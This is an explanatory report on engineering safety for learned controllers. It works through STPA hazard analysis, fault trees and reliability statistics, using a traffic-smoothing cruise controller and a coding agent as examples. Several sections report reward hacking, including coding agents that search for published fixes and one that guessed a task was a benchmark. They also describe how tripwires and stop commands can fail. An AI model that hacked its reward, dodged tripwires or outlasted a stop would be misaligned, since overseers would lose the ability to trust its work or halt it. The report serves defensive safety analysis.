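# Engineering Safety Mechanisms for Learned Control Systems: Verification, Reward Limits and Tripwires

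## What a learned control system is and how it can cause harm

A control system is a device or program that keeps a process in a desired condition by measuring it and acting on it. Thermostats, autopilots and the cruise control in a car are all control systems. Engineers have traditionally written by hand the rule that turns measurements into actions. In a learned control system, the rule is a policy, usually a neural network, that a training algorithm adjusts until its actions match example data or score well on some measure. The resulting *learned controller* can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a rule, but it comes without a description of what it does in each situation, which is where safety engineers normally start.

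### The closed loop

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, explains control with a thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, the boiler is the actuator it acts through, and the air in the room is the controlled process. A sensor reads the air temperature and sends it back to the thermostat as feedback. The controller and the controlled process form a *closed loop*, because each action changes the state from which the next action starts.

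A good score on single decisions proves little, because each decision affects the situation the controller faces next. A car that brakes slightly late is closer to the car in front at the next step, and has to act from there. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that analyzing a neural network's inputs and outputs alone cannot establish safety, because it leaves out the physics that the network acts on.

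### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and score. In the standard description, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, summarise, an agent receives an observation at each time step and takes an action. Its *policy* maps what it has observed and done so far to its next action. Along with each observation comes a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy π to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

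$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the expectation averages over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no other terms, so a consequence that changes none of the rewards does not affect what the policy learns.

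Games supply a score to use as the reward. Leike and colleagues point out that most real tasks do not. Somebody therefore has to provide a *grader*, the code, model or person that computes the reward. That reward is a stand-in for what the designer wanted.

### A cruise controller and a coding agent

The rest of this report uses two systems as examples. The first is a neural network that controls a car's speed behind another car. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues trained it to smooth out stop-and-go waves, using recorded traffic from a highway near Nashville (*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It has four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its main inputs are the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and it also receives some information about traffic further ahead. Its output is an acceleration between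 −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared.

The reward at each step is a sum of penalties for the energy used by the car and 24 simulated cars behind it, the square of the acceleration, a gap outside an allowed range, and a gap that is long relative to speed. With the published weights, the hardest braking adds a penalty of 0.02 × 3² = 0.18, and a gap outside the range adds 0.6. The discount factor was 0.999 and a training run lasted 50 decisions, so the last decision counted about 95% as much as the first.

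No term in that reward refers directly to collisions. Instead, hand-written code estimates the time to collision, using a slightly exaggerated value for the car's own speed. If the estimate is six seconds or less, the code overrides the network and brakes as hard as the controller is allowed to. When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, this rule sets a minimum gap of 30 metres. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes the deployment of controllers of this general kind in a highway field test with 100 automated vehicles.

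Researchers who try to prove properties of neural controllers mostly use a smaller car-following controller. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) specifies a network with five inputs and five layers of 20 units. The state updates every 0.1 seconds over a five-second window while the car in front brakes abruptly. A state is unsafe if the gap in metres is below 10 + 1.4 × the car's own speed in metres per second, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. With both cars at that speed, a 40-metre gap violates the benchmark but does not trigger the failsafe of Lichtlé and colleagues. Neither threshold is wrong, because "safe" has no meaning for a controller until someone defines which states it must avoid.

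The other example is a coding agent, a language model inside an ordinary program that runs the model's commands and returns their output. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual training set-up. The agent gets a copy of a software project from a past date and a description of a fault. When it has finished its repair, hidden tests run on the result, and the agent earns the reward if they pass. These tests fail on the original code and pass on the fix that the project's developers eventually published.

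The coding agent also has all the parts of a control loop. The project and the machine it sits on are the controlled process, commands serve as actuators, and printed output serves as a sensor. But the cruise controller has a single output with a fixed range, while the coding agent can issue any command its environment permits, including some that may access the grader.

### Three sources of harm

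A part can break. A failed radar reports 80 metres of clear road when there are 20, or the coding agent's machine runs out of memory halfway through an edit. The remedy is to repair the part, have a spare, or design the system to tolerate the loss.

A part can also work exactly as built but fail in conditions that its training did not cover. *NNV* (2020) presents a tool for checking neural networks. Its developers trained a cruise controller, again with five layers of 20 neurons, on a linear model of the car, and it performed well on that model. When they checked the same network against a nonlinear model, every case was unsafe. Any simulator differs from the real car in some similar way. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call this problem distributional shift, and they worry most about bad decisions that give no sign of being bad.

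This problem predates neural networks. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes adaptive controllers from the 1970s and 1980s, which estimated the properties of a process while controlling it. During long calm periods, the measurements held too little information to keep the estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted until the system suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation produced informative measurements, which corrected the estimates, and the system settled again. Designers could not foresee this from the controller alone because it happened only when the controller was connected to the real process.

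Finally, the agent can get high reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an imaginary cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can disable its vision, and if it gets reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. The cruise controller could have hacked its reward in a similar way, because a car can save energy and avoid acceleration by stopping or by keeping very large gaps. Lichtlé and colleagues added the penalties on gaps to prevent this.

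This problem has proved harder to prevent by design in coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for such agents, observes that tests can check whether a patch passes but not whether legitimate engineering produced it. An agent that finds the published fix and copies it may submit correct code. Gui tested how often agents look for the answer by running each model three times on each of 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment from which the answer had been removed. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the harder tasks, but the baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, did not.

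Those attempts gained no reward because there was nothing to find, so the result measures only a tendency to search. The tasks were also chosen for their difficulty, so the rates would presumably be lower in everyday work. The tendency is still a safety concern in itself. Gui notes that on a developer's own computer, the same kind of search would reach other projects and stored credentials.

Gui attributes the behaviour to earlier training in environments that leaked their answers. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not examine how the models were trained, but a developer's account makes it plausible. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, reports a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments and states that training can reinforce it. The report describes countermeasures, but the model's Flash version was among those that searched for answers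 in Gui's tests.

Reward hacking differs from the other two sources of harm because training reinforces it. More training on a flawed reward strengthens the hack and raises the score, whereas more varied training usually helps a controller that meets unfamiliar conditions. The sources can also combine. For example, a radar that fails in an unusual way can cause a distributional shift by feeding the network inputs unlike any in its training.

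It is less clear how much intent to read into a hack. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that a learner with an impossibly high score does not "know" that it is breaking rules and is doing what its designers specified. That description fits a cruise controller but fits a language model less well, because in at least one of Gui's runs the model guessed in its written reasoning that the task was a benchmark and used that guess to decide where to look. This matters to the engineer mainly because a safeguard that the agent can recognise is weaker than one it cannot.

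### The proposals of 2016

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when most writing on reward hacking was theoretical. The paper defines accidents as harm that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or an implementation mistake, and treats them as a practical machine learning problem. It briefly describes ten possible remedies for reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues call preliminary. Three of them are close to what engineers already do.

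**Careful engineering** means testing or formally verifying parts of the system and using computer security methods to isolate the agent from its reward signal. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. As with any software, nobody should expect careful engineering to catch every bug.

**Reward capping** puts an upper limit on the reward, so that an improbable strategy with an enormous reward is no longer worth pursuing. A cap does not stop a robot from closing its eyes, because that hack needs only the ordinary reward. The limit may also have to apply to the total reward rather than to each step.

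Designers can set trip wires by planting a few plausible vulnerabilities that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, monitoring them, and stopping the agent if it exploits one. Trip wires reveal reward hacking but don't fix it, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them and do damage elsewhere.

A fourth item on the list is the use of several different rewards at once, which applies an old engineering idea in a new setting. The authors worry that some bad behaviour may raise all the rewards together, which is also an old concern.

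The paper includes no experiments on any of this, and it does not explain how the pieces could be combined into an argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. Other branches of engineering have worked on that problem for much longer.

### What classical safety engineering supplies

This report uses four of its terms throughout. Leveson and Thomas define a *hazard* as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For the cruise controller, too short a gap to the car in front is a hazard. It causes no crash as long as that car keeps moving, but the designer does not control that car. For the coding agent, access to a company's passwords during a routine repair would be a hazard.

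A *failure* occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires, but hazards can arise without one. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with touchdown sensors on its landing legs. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements did not include it. Although no component had broken, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

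*Redundancy* means having more than one part that can do the same job, in case one fails. A *fail-safe state* is one the system enters when something goes wrong and in which it can do little harm. For a coding agent, this is easy to arrange in principle, by halting the program and withdrawing its access. A car travelling at 30 metres per second can't enter such a state immediately. Braking at the 3 metres per second squared that the traffic-smoothing controller may use, it needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, with other cars behind it.

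Engineers developed these ideas for parts with written specifications and known ways of failing. In a steel tank, for example, moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers understand each step, can estimate how likely it is, and can put a barrier between one step and the next. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate a newer method of their own, say this approach assumes that parts behave the same alone as together, that they operate independently, that feedback loops do not complicate matters, and that failures occur at random with some probability. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical equipment.

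Software already fits the last assumption poorly, because a program does not wear out, and a design error in it gives the same wrong output every time the triggering input arrives. A learned controller also fits the other assumptions poorly, because it sits in a feedback loop by design and there may be no adequate description to compare its behaviour with. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, notes that a deep-learning system is too complex for anyone to describe in full. This makes it hard to assess under IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics and software. The coding agent's test suite is the nearest thing it has to a specification, and a reward hack can pass every test.

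## Finding the hazards

Hazard analysis is the search for states in which a system could do harm and the ways it could get into them. Engineers prefer to do it before they build anything, because a flaw in a design is easy to fix. The analysis produces requirements, which are statements of what the finished system must always or never do. For a learned controller, these requirements partly replace the missing specification and give engineers something to test, prove or monitor besides the training score.

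### Going through the parts

*Failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, works upward from components. The analyst lists every part, writes down each way it can fail, and traces the effect on the rest of the system. The cruise controller's radar could lose its signal, report a wrong distance or freeze. If its reading freezes at 80 metres, the car keeps its speed while the real gap shrinks. The analyst therefore requires the software to detect when a reading has stopped updating.

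A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, starts from deviations instead of failures. Chemical engineers developed it for process plants. A team takes each stage of a process, states what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". If the team applies "late" to the cruise controller's braking command, it quickly identifies collision as a hazard.

Both methods find real problems, but they depend on a description of what each part should do, so they can miss accidents in which nothing broke, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Another such accident happened in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software held back the braking systems until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, through signs such as 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear leg and wheels turning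 at 72 knots or more. One side touched down first, and the wheels slid on the water. As Thomas (2018) recounts, the wheel brakes took four seconds to engage and the thrust reversers nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus afterwards lowered the weight threshold to two tons.

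A system can therefore be reliable but unsafe, as the A320's landing logic was. It can also be unreliable but safe, which may be true of a cruise controller that keeps switching itself off and returning control to an alert driver. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) illustrates this relationship between reliability and safety with overlapping circles.

A neural policy is harder still to analyze because it has no parts with stated jobs. In a conventional design, engineers divide the work among modules for perception, path planning and motor control. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that FMEA and fault trees rely on this division, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning maps observations straight to actions. An analyst could list all 256 hidden neurons in the traffic-smoothing network, but nobody assigned any of them a job, so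 it is unclear what it would mean for one to fail. The analyst is left with a single row for the whole network, "commands the wrong acceleration", which is true but not very useful.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, starts with the harm and works down to its possible causes. It treats an accident as the failure of some controller, human or machine, to keep the system within safe limits. A broken part is one of many possible reasons for that failure.

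The analyst works in four steps, starting with *losses*, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as injury or a leak of sensitive information. Next, the analyst identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses. Each hazard must describe the whole system, as in "the car is too close to the one in front", rather than a cause such as "brake failure". The analyst then restates each hazard as a *constraint* that would prevent it, such as a minimum distance the car must keep, and adds a further constraint on what must happen if the hazard arises anyway.

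The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. Each controller has a rule for choosing actions and a *process model*, a representation of the thing it controls. Thomas (2024) traces the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a process model that wrongly showed the spacecraft as already on the ground.

The analyst then takes every command in the diagram and looks for *unsafe control actions*, which come in four kinds:

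- The controller does not give the command when the situation requires it.
- It gives the command when it should not, or with the wrong size or direction.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Each entry has to state the context in which the command is unsafe, since nobody would design a system with a command that was always unsafe. The analyst assumes the worst conditions and keeps an entry even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

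The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for these scenarios, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) summarises as four places to look. A controller may choose badly despite correct feedback, or it may receive bad feedback. A correct command may never take effect, or the process may receive it but respond unexpectedly.

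### The cruise controller

Adaptive cruise control is a familiar test case. *Experiences with applying STPA to software-intensive systems in the automotive domain* (2013) reports an early analysis, and *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system* (2022) combines STPA with HAZOP and fault trees. The short analysis here uses the traffic-smoothing controller as an illustration.

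The losses are injury, damage to vehicles and the failure to smooth traffic. One hazard (H1) is a gap below the minimum for the current speed, and another (H2) is a car moving much more slowly than the traffic behind it. The constraint for H1 needs a number, such as one of the two minimum gaps from the previous section.

In the control structure, the driver sits at the top and can brake or switch the system off. Below the driver are the network and its failsafe code, and below them is the car. Going through the braking command gives the following:

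| Kind | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The network does not brake while the gap is closing and near the minimum (H1) | Something other than the network must be able to start braking |
| Given wrongly | The network brakes hard on a clear road with a car close behind (H2) | Hard braking needs evidence of an obstacle |
| Wrong size | The controller brakes too weakly for the way the car in front is slowing (H1) | Some controller must be able to supply the missing braking |
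| Too late | Braking starts when the gap is already too short to match speeds (H1) | The intervention threshold must follow from the available braking |
| Stopped too soon | Braking ends while the car is still closing on the one in front (H1) | Braking must continue until the gap is safe again |

The row on weak braking turns out to matter most. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, which is exactly where the failsafe code intervenes. The car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a figure chosen for illustration, and the controller responds in the same instant with its maximum of 3. The cars collide after about 4.5 seconds, with a speed difference of 13 metres per second. To avoid this, the gap at the start would have to be at least

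$$d = \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{1}{a_{\text{front}}}\right) = \frac{30^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{6}\right) = 75 \text{ metres}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of both cars and the two $a$ terms are their braking rates. No part fails in this scenario, and better training would not help, because the design itself sets the limit. Either the car must keep a much longer gap, or the driver or a separate emergency brake must provide the braking that the controller cannot.

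If the design relies on the driver, the driver's own process model matters. A driver who believes that the car is handling the situation will brake late, so the car must warn the driver when the controller reaches its limit. Other loss scenarios involve a radar that tracks a car in the next lane on a bend, a foot resting on the accelerator, and ice. In the scenario peculiar to a learned controller, the network receives correct measurements and still chooses badly. Engineers have to find that bad choice by experiment or proof, because they can't read the faulty rule or belief in a network as they can in ordinary software.

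### The coding agent

The coding agent is part of two control loops, and STPA is useful for seeing both at once. When the agent works, it issues commands to the project, and an engineer can instruct it, change its permissions or stop it. During training, the training program is the controller, the agent is the controlled process, the reward is the control action, and the test results are the feedback.

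This makes reward hacking an ordinary unsafe control action, in which the grader gives a reward when the tests pass but the fault is still there. Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios include the general cause, which is feedback that is accurate but measures the wrong property. The table should also include the opposite error, in which the grader withholds reward from a sound repair because a hidden test expects one particular solution. This error encourages the agent to guess at the test. The agent must therefore not be able to alter what the grader measures, and the grader needs some evidence of how the agent reached its result.

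Carlucci and colleagues list unsafe actions an agent may take while working, such as running shell commands that go beyond the task and writing code after the engineer has cancelled it. They also describe ways a stop command can fail. It may work only if the process being halted cooperates. Programs the agent started may keep running after it ends. Reducing the agent's permissions may have no effect if it still holds a credential issued earlier, and automated systems may already have picked up its output. Halting the program is therefore not enough to put a coding agent in a fail-safe state. The stop has to act from outside the agent, cover everything the agent started, and cancel its credentials as well as its permissions.

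### Dividing the task instead of the network

Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to neural policies by splitting the mission into phases and leaving the network whole. Their example was a simulated drone delivering a package in a forest. The first hazard they listed was the drone breaching its minimum separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles.

The researchers trained one policy on the whole mission for 20 million time steps. They then divided successful flights into three phases, takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, to test each one separately. The published results concern obstacle avoidance. The drone started a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach the same distance on the far side. Each condition had 20 runs.

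| Wind (metres per second) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 100% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90% of runs with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Because the policy has no separate command for avoiding obstacles, the researchers treated the whole manoeuvre as the control action and sorted its failures into the usual kinds. They attributed most failures to manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They could link failures to conditions such as wind, but not to a cause inside the network.

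Results like these can set *operating limits*, the conditions under which engineers have shown a system to be acceptably safe. Senczyszyn and colleagues judged the drone safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles that do not vary in size. They tested no wind speeds between 4.5 and 9, so the limit is the highest speed with a good result, and nobody knows where performance drops between the two. To stay within the limit, the drone or its operator must also be able to measure the wind and respond safely when it rises.

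The chosen limit is generous. The drone breached the minimum separation even in the windless runs that counted as successes, so the hazard at the top of the list occurred under the easiest condition tested. By the study's own constraint, the tests did not show that obstacle avoidance was safe under any conditions. The sample is also small, and one failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 25%.

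The researchers responded by adding training stages with increasing wind, each 3 million steps long, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not report how the retrained drone performed, so the study shows that the method can find weaknesses but not whether its findings lead to a safer policy.

### STPA applied to frontier AI

From 2025, researchers also applied STPA to the most advanced AI systems and the companies that run them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed a research agent inside an AI company. It found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that were not explicit in a published safety argument for the same scenario, although that argument was only a sketch.

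In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the control loop to organise the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They observe that a hazard could arise even if every AI in a system operated exactly as trained, which is similar to what happened in the Warsaw accident. Their framework covers a single controller in operation. It does not yet cover interactions between several agents, or systems that change their own training, and they call its use for artificial general intelligence an open question.

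Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent that a developer uses internally. Their clearest finding is that a safety team can make the right decision to stop an agent and still be too late, because approval takes too long or the warning is waiting in a queue. In the public descriptions they drew on, a person sees a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. They derive the constraint that oversight must be faster than the agent's safety-relevant actions. When it is not, the developer must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

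The researchers also describe reviewers who stop checking an agent because its record is good, and safety criteria that the system being judged comes to influence. For example, tests written by the agent can accumulate in a codebase until they become the standard for its later work. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal these problems. However, the researchers reconstructed a generic company from public documents, so these are candidate hazards that a real developer would have to check. They did not rank the hazards, because the data needed to estimate severity and likelihood are not public.

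### Whether the list can be complete

The main objection to all such analysis is that it cannot prove it has found everything. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is reasonable for the categories themselves, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can go wrong in its content, timing or duration. But complete categories do not guarantee that the analyst has drawn every controller, thought of every context or started from the right hazards.

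*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to draft an STPA. The tool has a slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. The content of the slots still depends on the model. When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models arrived at all eight principles the researchers had derived for governing such tools, while a weaker pair arrived at three.

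A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to generate 1,159 hazards for an app that recommends hiking trails, then merged them into 50. The 50 included recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which they had not expected to find, but also failing to personalise the recommendations.

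Defenders of STPA reply that other approaches are worse. Mylius argues that without a systematic method it is hard even to check coverage, because there is no structure in which to spot gaps. Thomas designed his formal scenarios partly so that reviewers could look for missing ones. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and more, and sometimes it alone found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. However, Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and comparing methods cannot show what all of them missed. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

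This is a good argument for using STPA instead of the expert workshops and internal discussions that Mylius found in AI companies' safety frameworks. It does not justify claiming that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with every hazard. A hazard missing from the list produces no requirement, so nobody proves a property or builds a monitor with it in mind. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same sources, and they value STPA because it records each judgement so that others can check it.

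## Fault trees and failure rates when one part is learned

After listing hazards, engineers usually want to know how often each one is likely to cause harm. They often use a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks an accident down into combinations of causes. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a probability for every cause at the bottom of the tree, and a learned controller does not come with a known probability of failure.

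### Gates and cut sets

The analyst writes the accident at the top of the page and works down, asking at each level what would be enough to cause the event above. A gate connects each event to its causes. An AND gate means the event happens only if all the causes happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The analyst stops at *basic events*, such as a valve that sticks, which ideally have a known failure rate.

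If two events A and B are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = 1 - (1 - P(A))(1 - P(B)) \approx P(A) + P(B)$$

The approximation holds when both probabilities are small.

A *cut set* is a group of basic events that together cause the accident, and it is *minimal* if the accident no longer follows when any one of them is removed. Minimal cut sets are useful even without probabilities, because a cut set with only one event is a fault that can cause the accident by itself. When all the events are rare, the sum of the minimal cut sets' probabilities is a good estimate of the probability of the accident.

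Engineers also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate, which they divide among the parts. Electronic Design's *Define and state your safety requirements design and test* calls this a dependability budget. The article cites a 1980 observation by Bev Littlewood, who studies software reliability, that programmers given such a budget tended to reply that they already used the best methods and that estimating reliability would not help them.

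### A tree for the cruise controller

In this example, which uses invented figures, the accident at the top of the fault tree is the car carrying out a dangerous acceleration command. The network issues such a command once in 1,000 hours of driving. A runtime monitor, a simple component that checks commands and can override the network, fails to stop one in 1,000 of these commands. A radar fault that blinds both the network and the monitor occurs once in 10 million hours.

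| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command AND monitor fails | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Radar fault | none needed | 1 in 10 million |
| Either (OR) | sum | 1.1 in 1 million |

The network has a failure rate per hour, but the monitor has a probability of failure per demand, because it matters only when the network issues a command that should be stopped. Multiplying the two relies on the often false assumption that the monitor is no more likely to fail on the network's wrong commands than on its other commands.

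The network and monitor account for about 91% of the total. If the network's true rate is ten times higher, at one in 100 hours, the total rises to about 10 in a million. A tenfold error in the radar figure would raise it only to 2 in a million. The total therefore depends heavily on the network's failure rate, which is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain.

The tree also contains only causes that somebody thought of. It has no branch for the case in the previous section where every part works but the car in front brakes harder than the controller is allowed to. If that happened once in 100,000 hours, it would add 10 per million hours, about nine times the total in the table.

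### Where a failure rate comes from

A manufacturer can run many copies of a valve until they fail, and the results give a fairly good estimate of how long another valve of the same type will last under similar conditions.

Software, which does not wear out, has no equivalent. It still appears to fail at random, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why: the outside world sends it an unpredictable series of inputs, and some of them trigger a fault. If each input has the same probability $p$ of doing so, and $K$ inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

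$$P(t) = 1 - (1 - p)^{Kt}$$

A trained network fits this description. Given the same inputs, the cruise controller produces the same acceleration every time. (A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, but its weights and input still determine the probabilities.) A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36 million decisions in 1,000 hours, so the rate in the tree means one dangerous decision in 36 million. That rate depends on the roads as well as the network.

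Suppose, in another invented case, that the network fails only when a car cuts in sharply during heavy rain. It might fail once in 10,000 hours in a city with little rain, and once in 50 hours on a commuter motorway in a rainy region. The failure rate is 200 times higher on the motorway, although the network's weights are the same.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment. They saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Mechanical engineers can partly get around this by building a part to withstand more load than it will carry. Software usually has no equivalent of load, because its failures come from particular combinations of events.

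Changing the weights can also change the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired version for a long time without trouble. A programmer who changes one line can at least study that line, but retraining may alter every weight in a network. Test results from the old network then apply to the new one only if there is reason to think the two behave alike.

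### How much testing a low rate requires

The obvious alternative is to run the system and count failures. Suppose it gets through $n$ independent trials without one. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of it satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

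Under the *rule of three*, if $n$ trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The drone in the previous section succeeded in all 20 of its windless flights, so we can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 15%. The rule also applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

| Rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one car driving continuously |
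|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |

A fleet of 1,000 cars could reach 30 million hours in about three and a half years, if nobody changed the software in the meantime. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Fault trees are attractive because they reduce the testing needed, as the table shows. An engineer can test the network for 3,000 hours and the monitor on 3,000 dangerous commands, multiply the results, and claim roughly one failure per million hours without driving for 3 million hours. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the network and monitor fail independently.

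In 1993, both pairs of researchers applied this kind of reasoning to software whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli used an aviation requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. At that rate, a single test unit would take more than a million years, on average, to fail for the first time, and 10,000 units running together would take 114 years to produce a first failure.

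Fixing faults as they appear does not make a program reliable enough, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 faults were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

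Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person with no other information should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. Their answer for the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 3,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 3,000, and about a 9% chance of running another 30,000. A much stronger claim requires strong grounds for confidence from before the test. A good development method provides some confidence, but not much. By a similar calculation, a method that has worked ten times out of ten still has a one in 12 chance of failing the next time. An AI company makes this kind of argument when it relies on its training process having produced safe models so far.

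Simulation can now supply more of the test hours than it once could. Butler and Finelli found that faster testing helps only with slow systems, such as one that receives a single input per day, but computing is much cheaper now, and an engineer can run thousands of simulated cars at once. The simulated traffic must still contain dangerous situations in the same proportions as real traffic, and the simulated car must respond as the real one would. The NNV controller's good results, for example, did not carry over from a linear model of the car to a nonlinear one.

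Standards have not settled how to handle software failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, left out software faults. They consider such an exemption unreasonable when everything else has a numerical requirement. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

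Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, suggest designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on figures that nobody can determine accurately. In the cruise controller's tree, the engineer could assume that the network issues a dangerous command every hour. The monitor could then miss only one dangerous command in a million if that branch is to stay at one failure per million hours. This requirement is severe, but it applies to a much simpler component, which engineers are more likely to be able to analyse completely.

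### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, counts 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, enough to allow some statistics. Over that distance, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), a difference of 841 crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a reduction of 81% over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute took the mileage from Waymo but decided for itself which crashes to count.

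This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on city streets than the drivers they are compared with. Injury crashes are frequent enough to measure, and the gap is too large to be chance. Fatal crashes are rarer, and Waymo says it does not yet have the mileage for a separate comparison. By the rule of three, a kind of crash that had never happened in 271 million miles could still have a true rate as high as one per 90 million miles. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour, which is a guess, they have driven for about 13.6 million hours. That is less than half the hours required by the last row of the table, and those hours are spread across many versions of the software.

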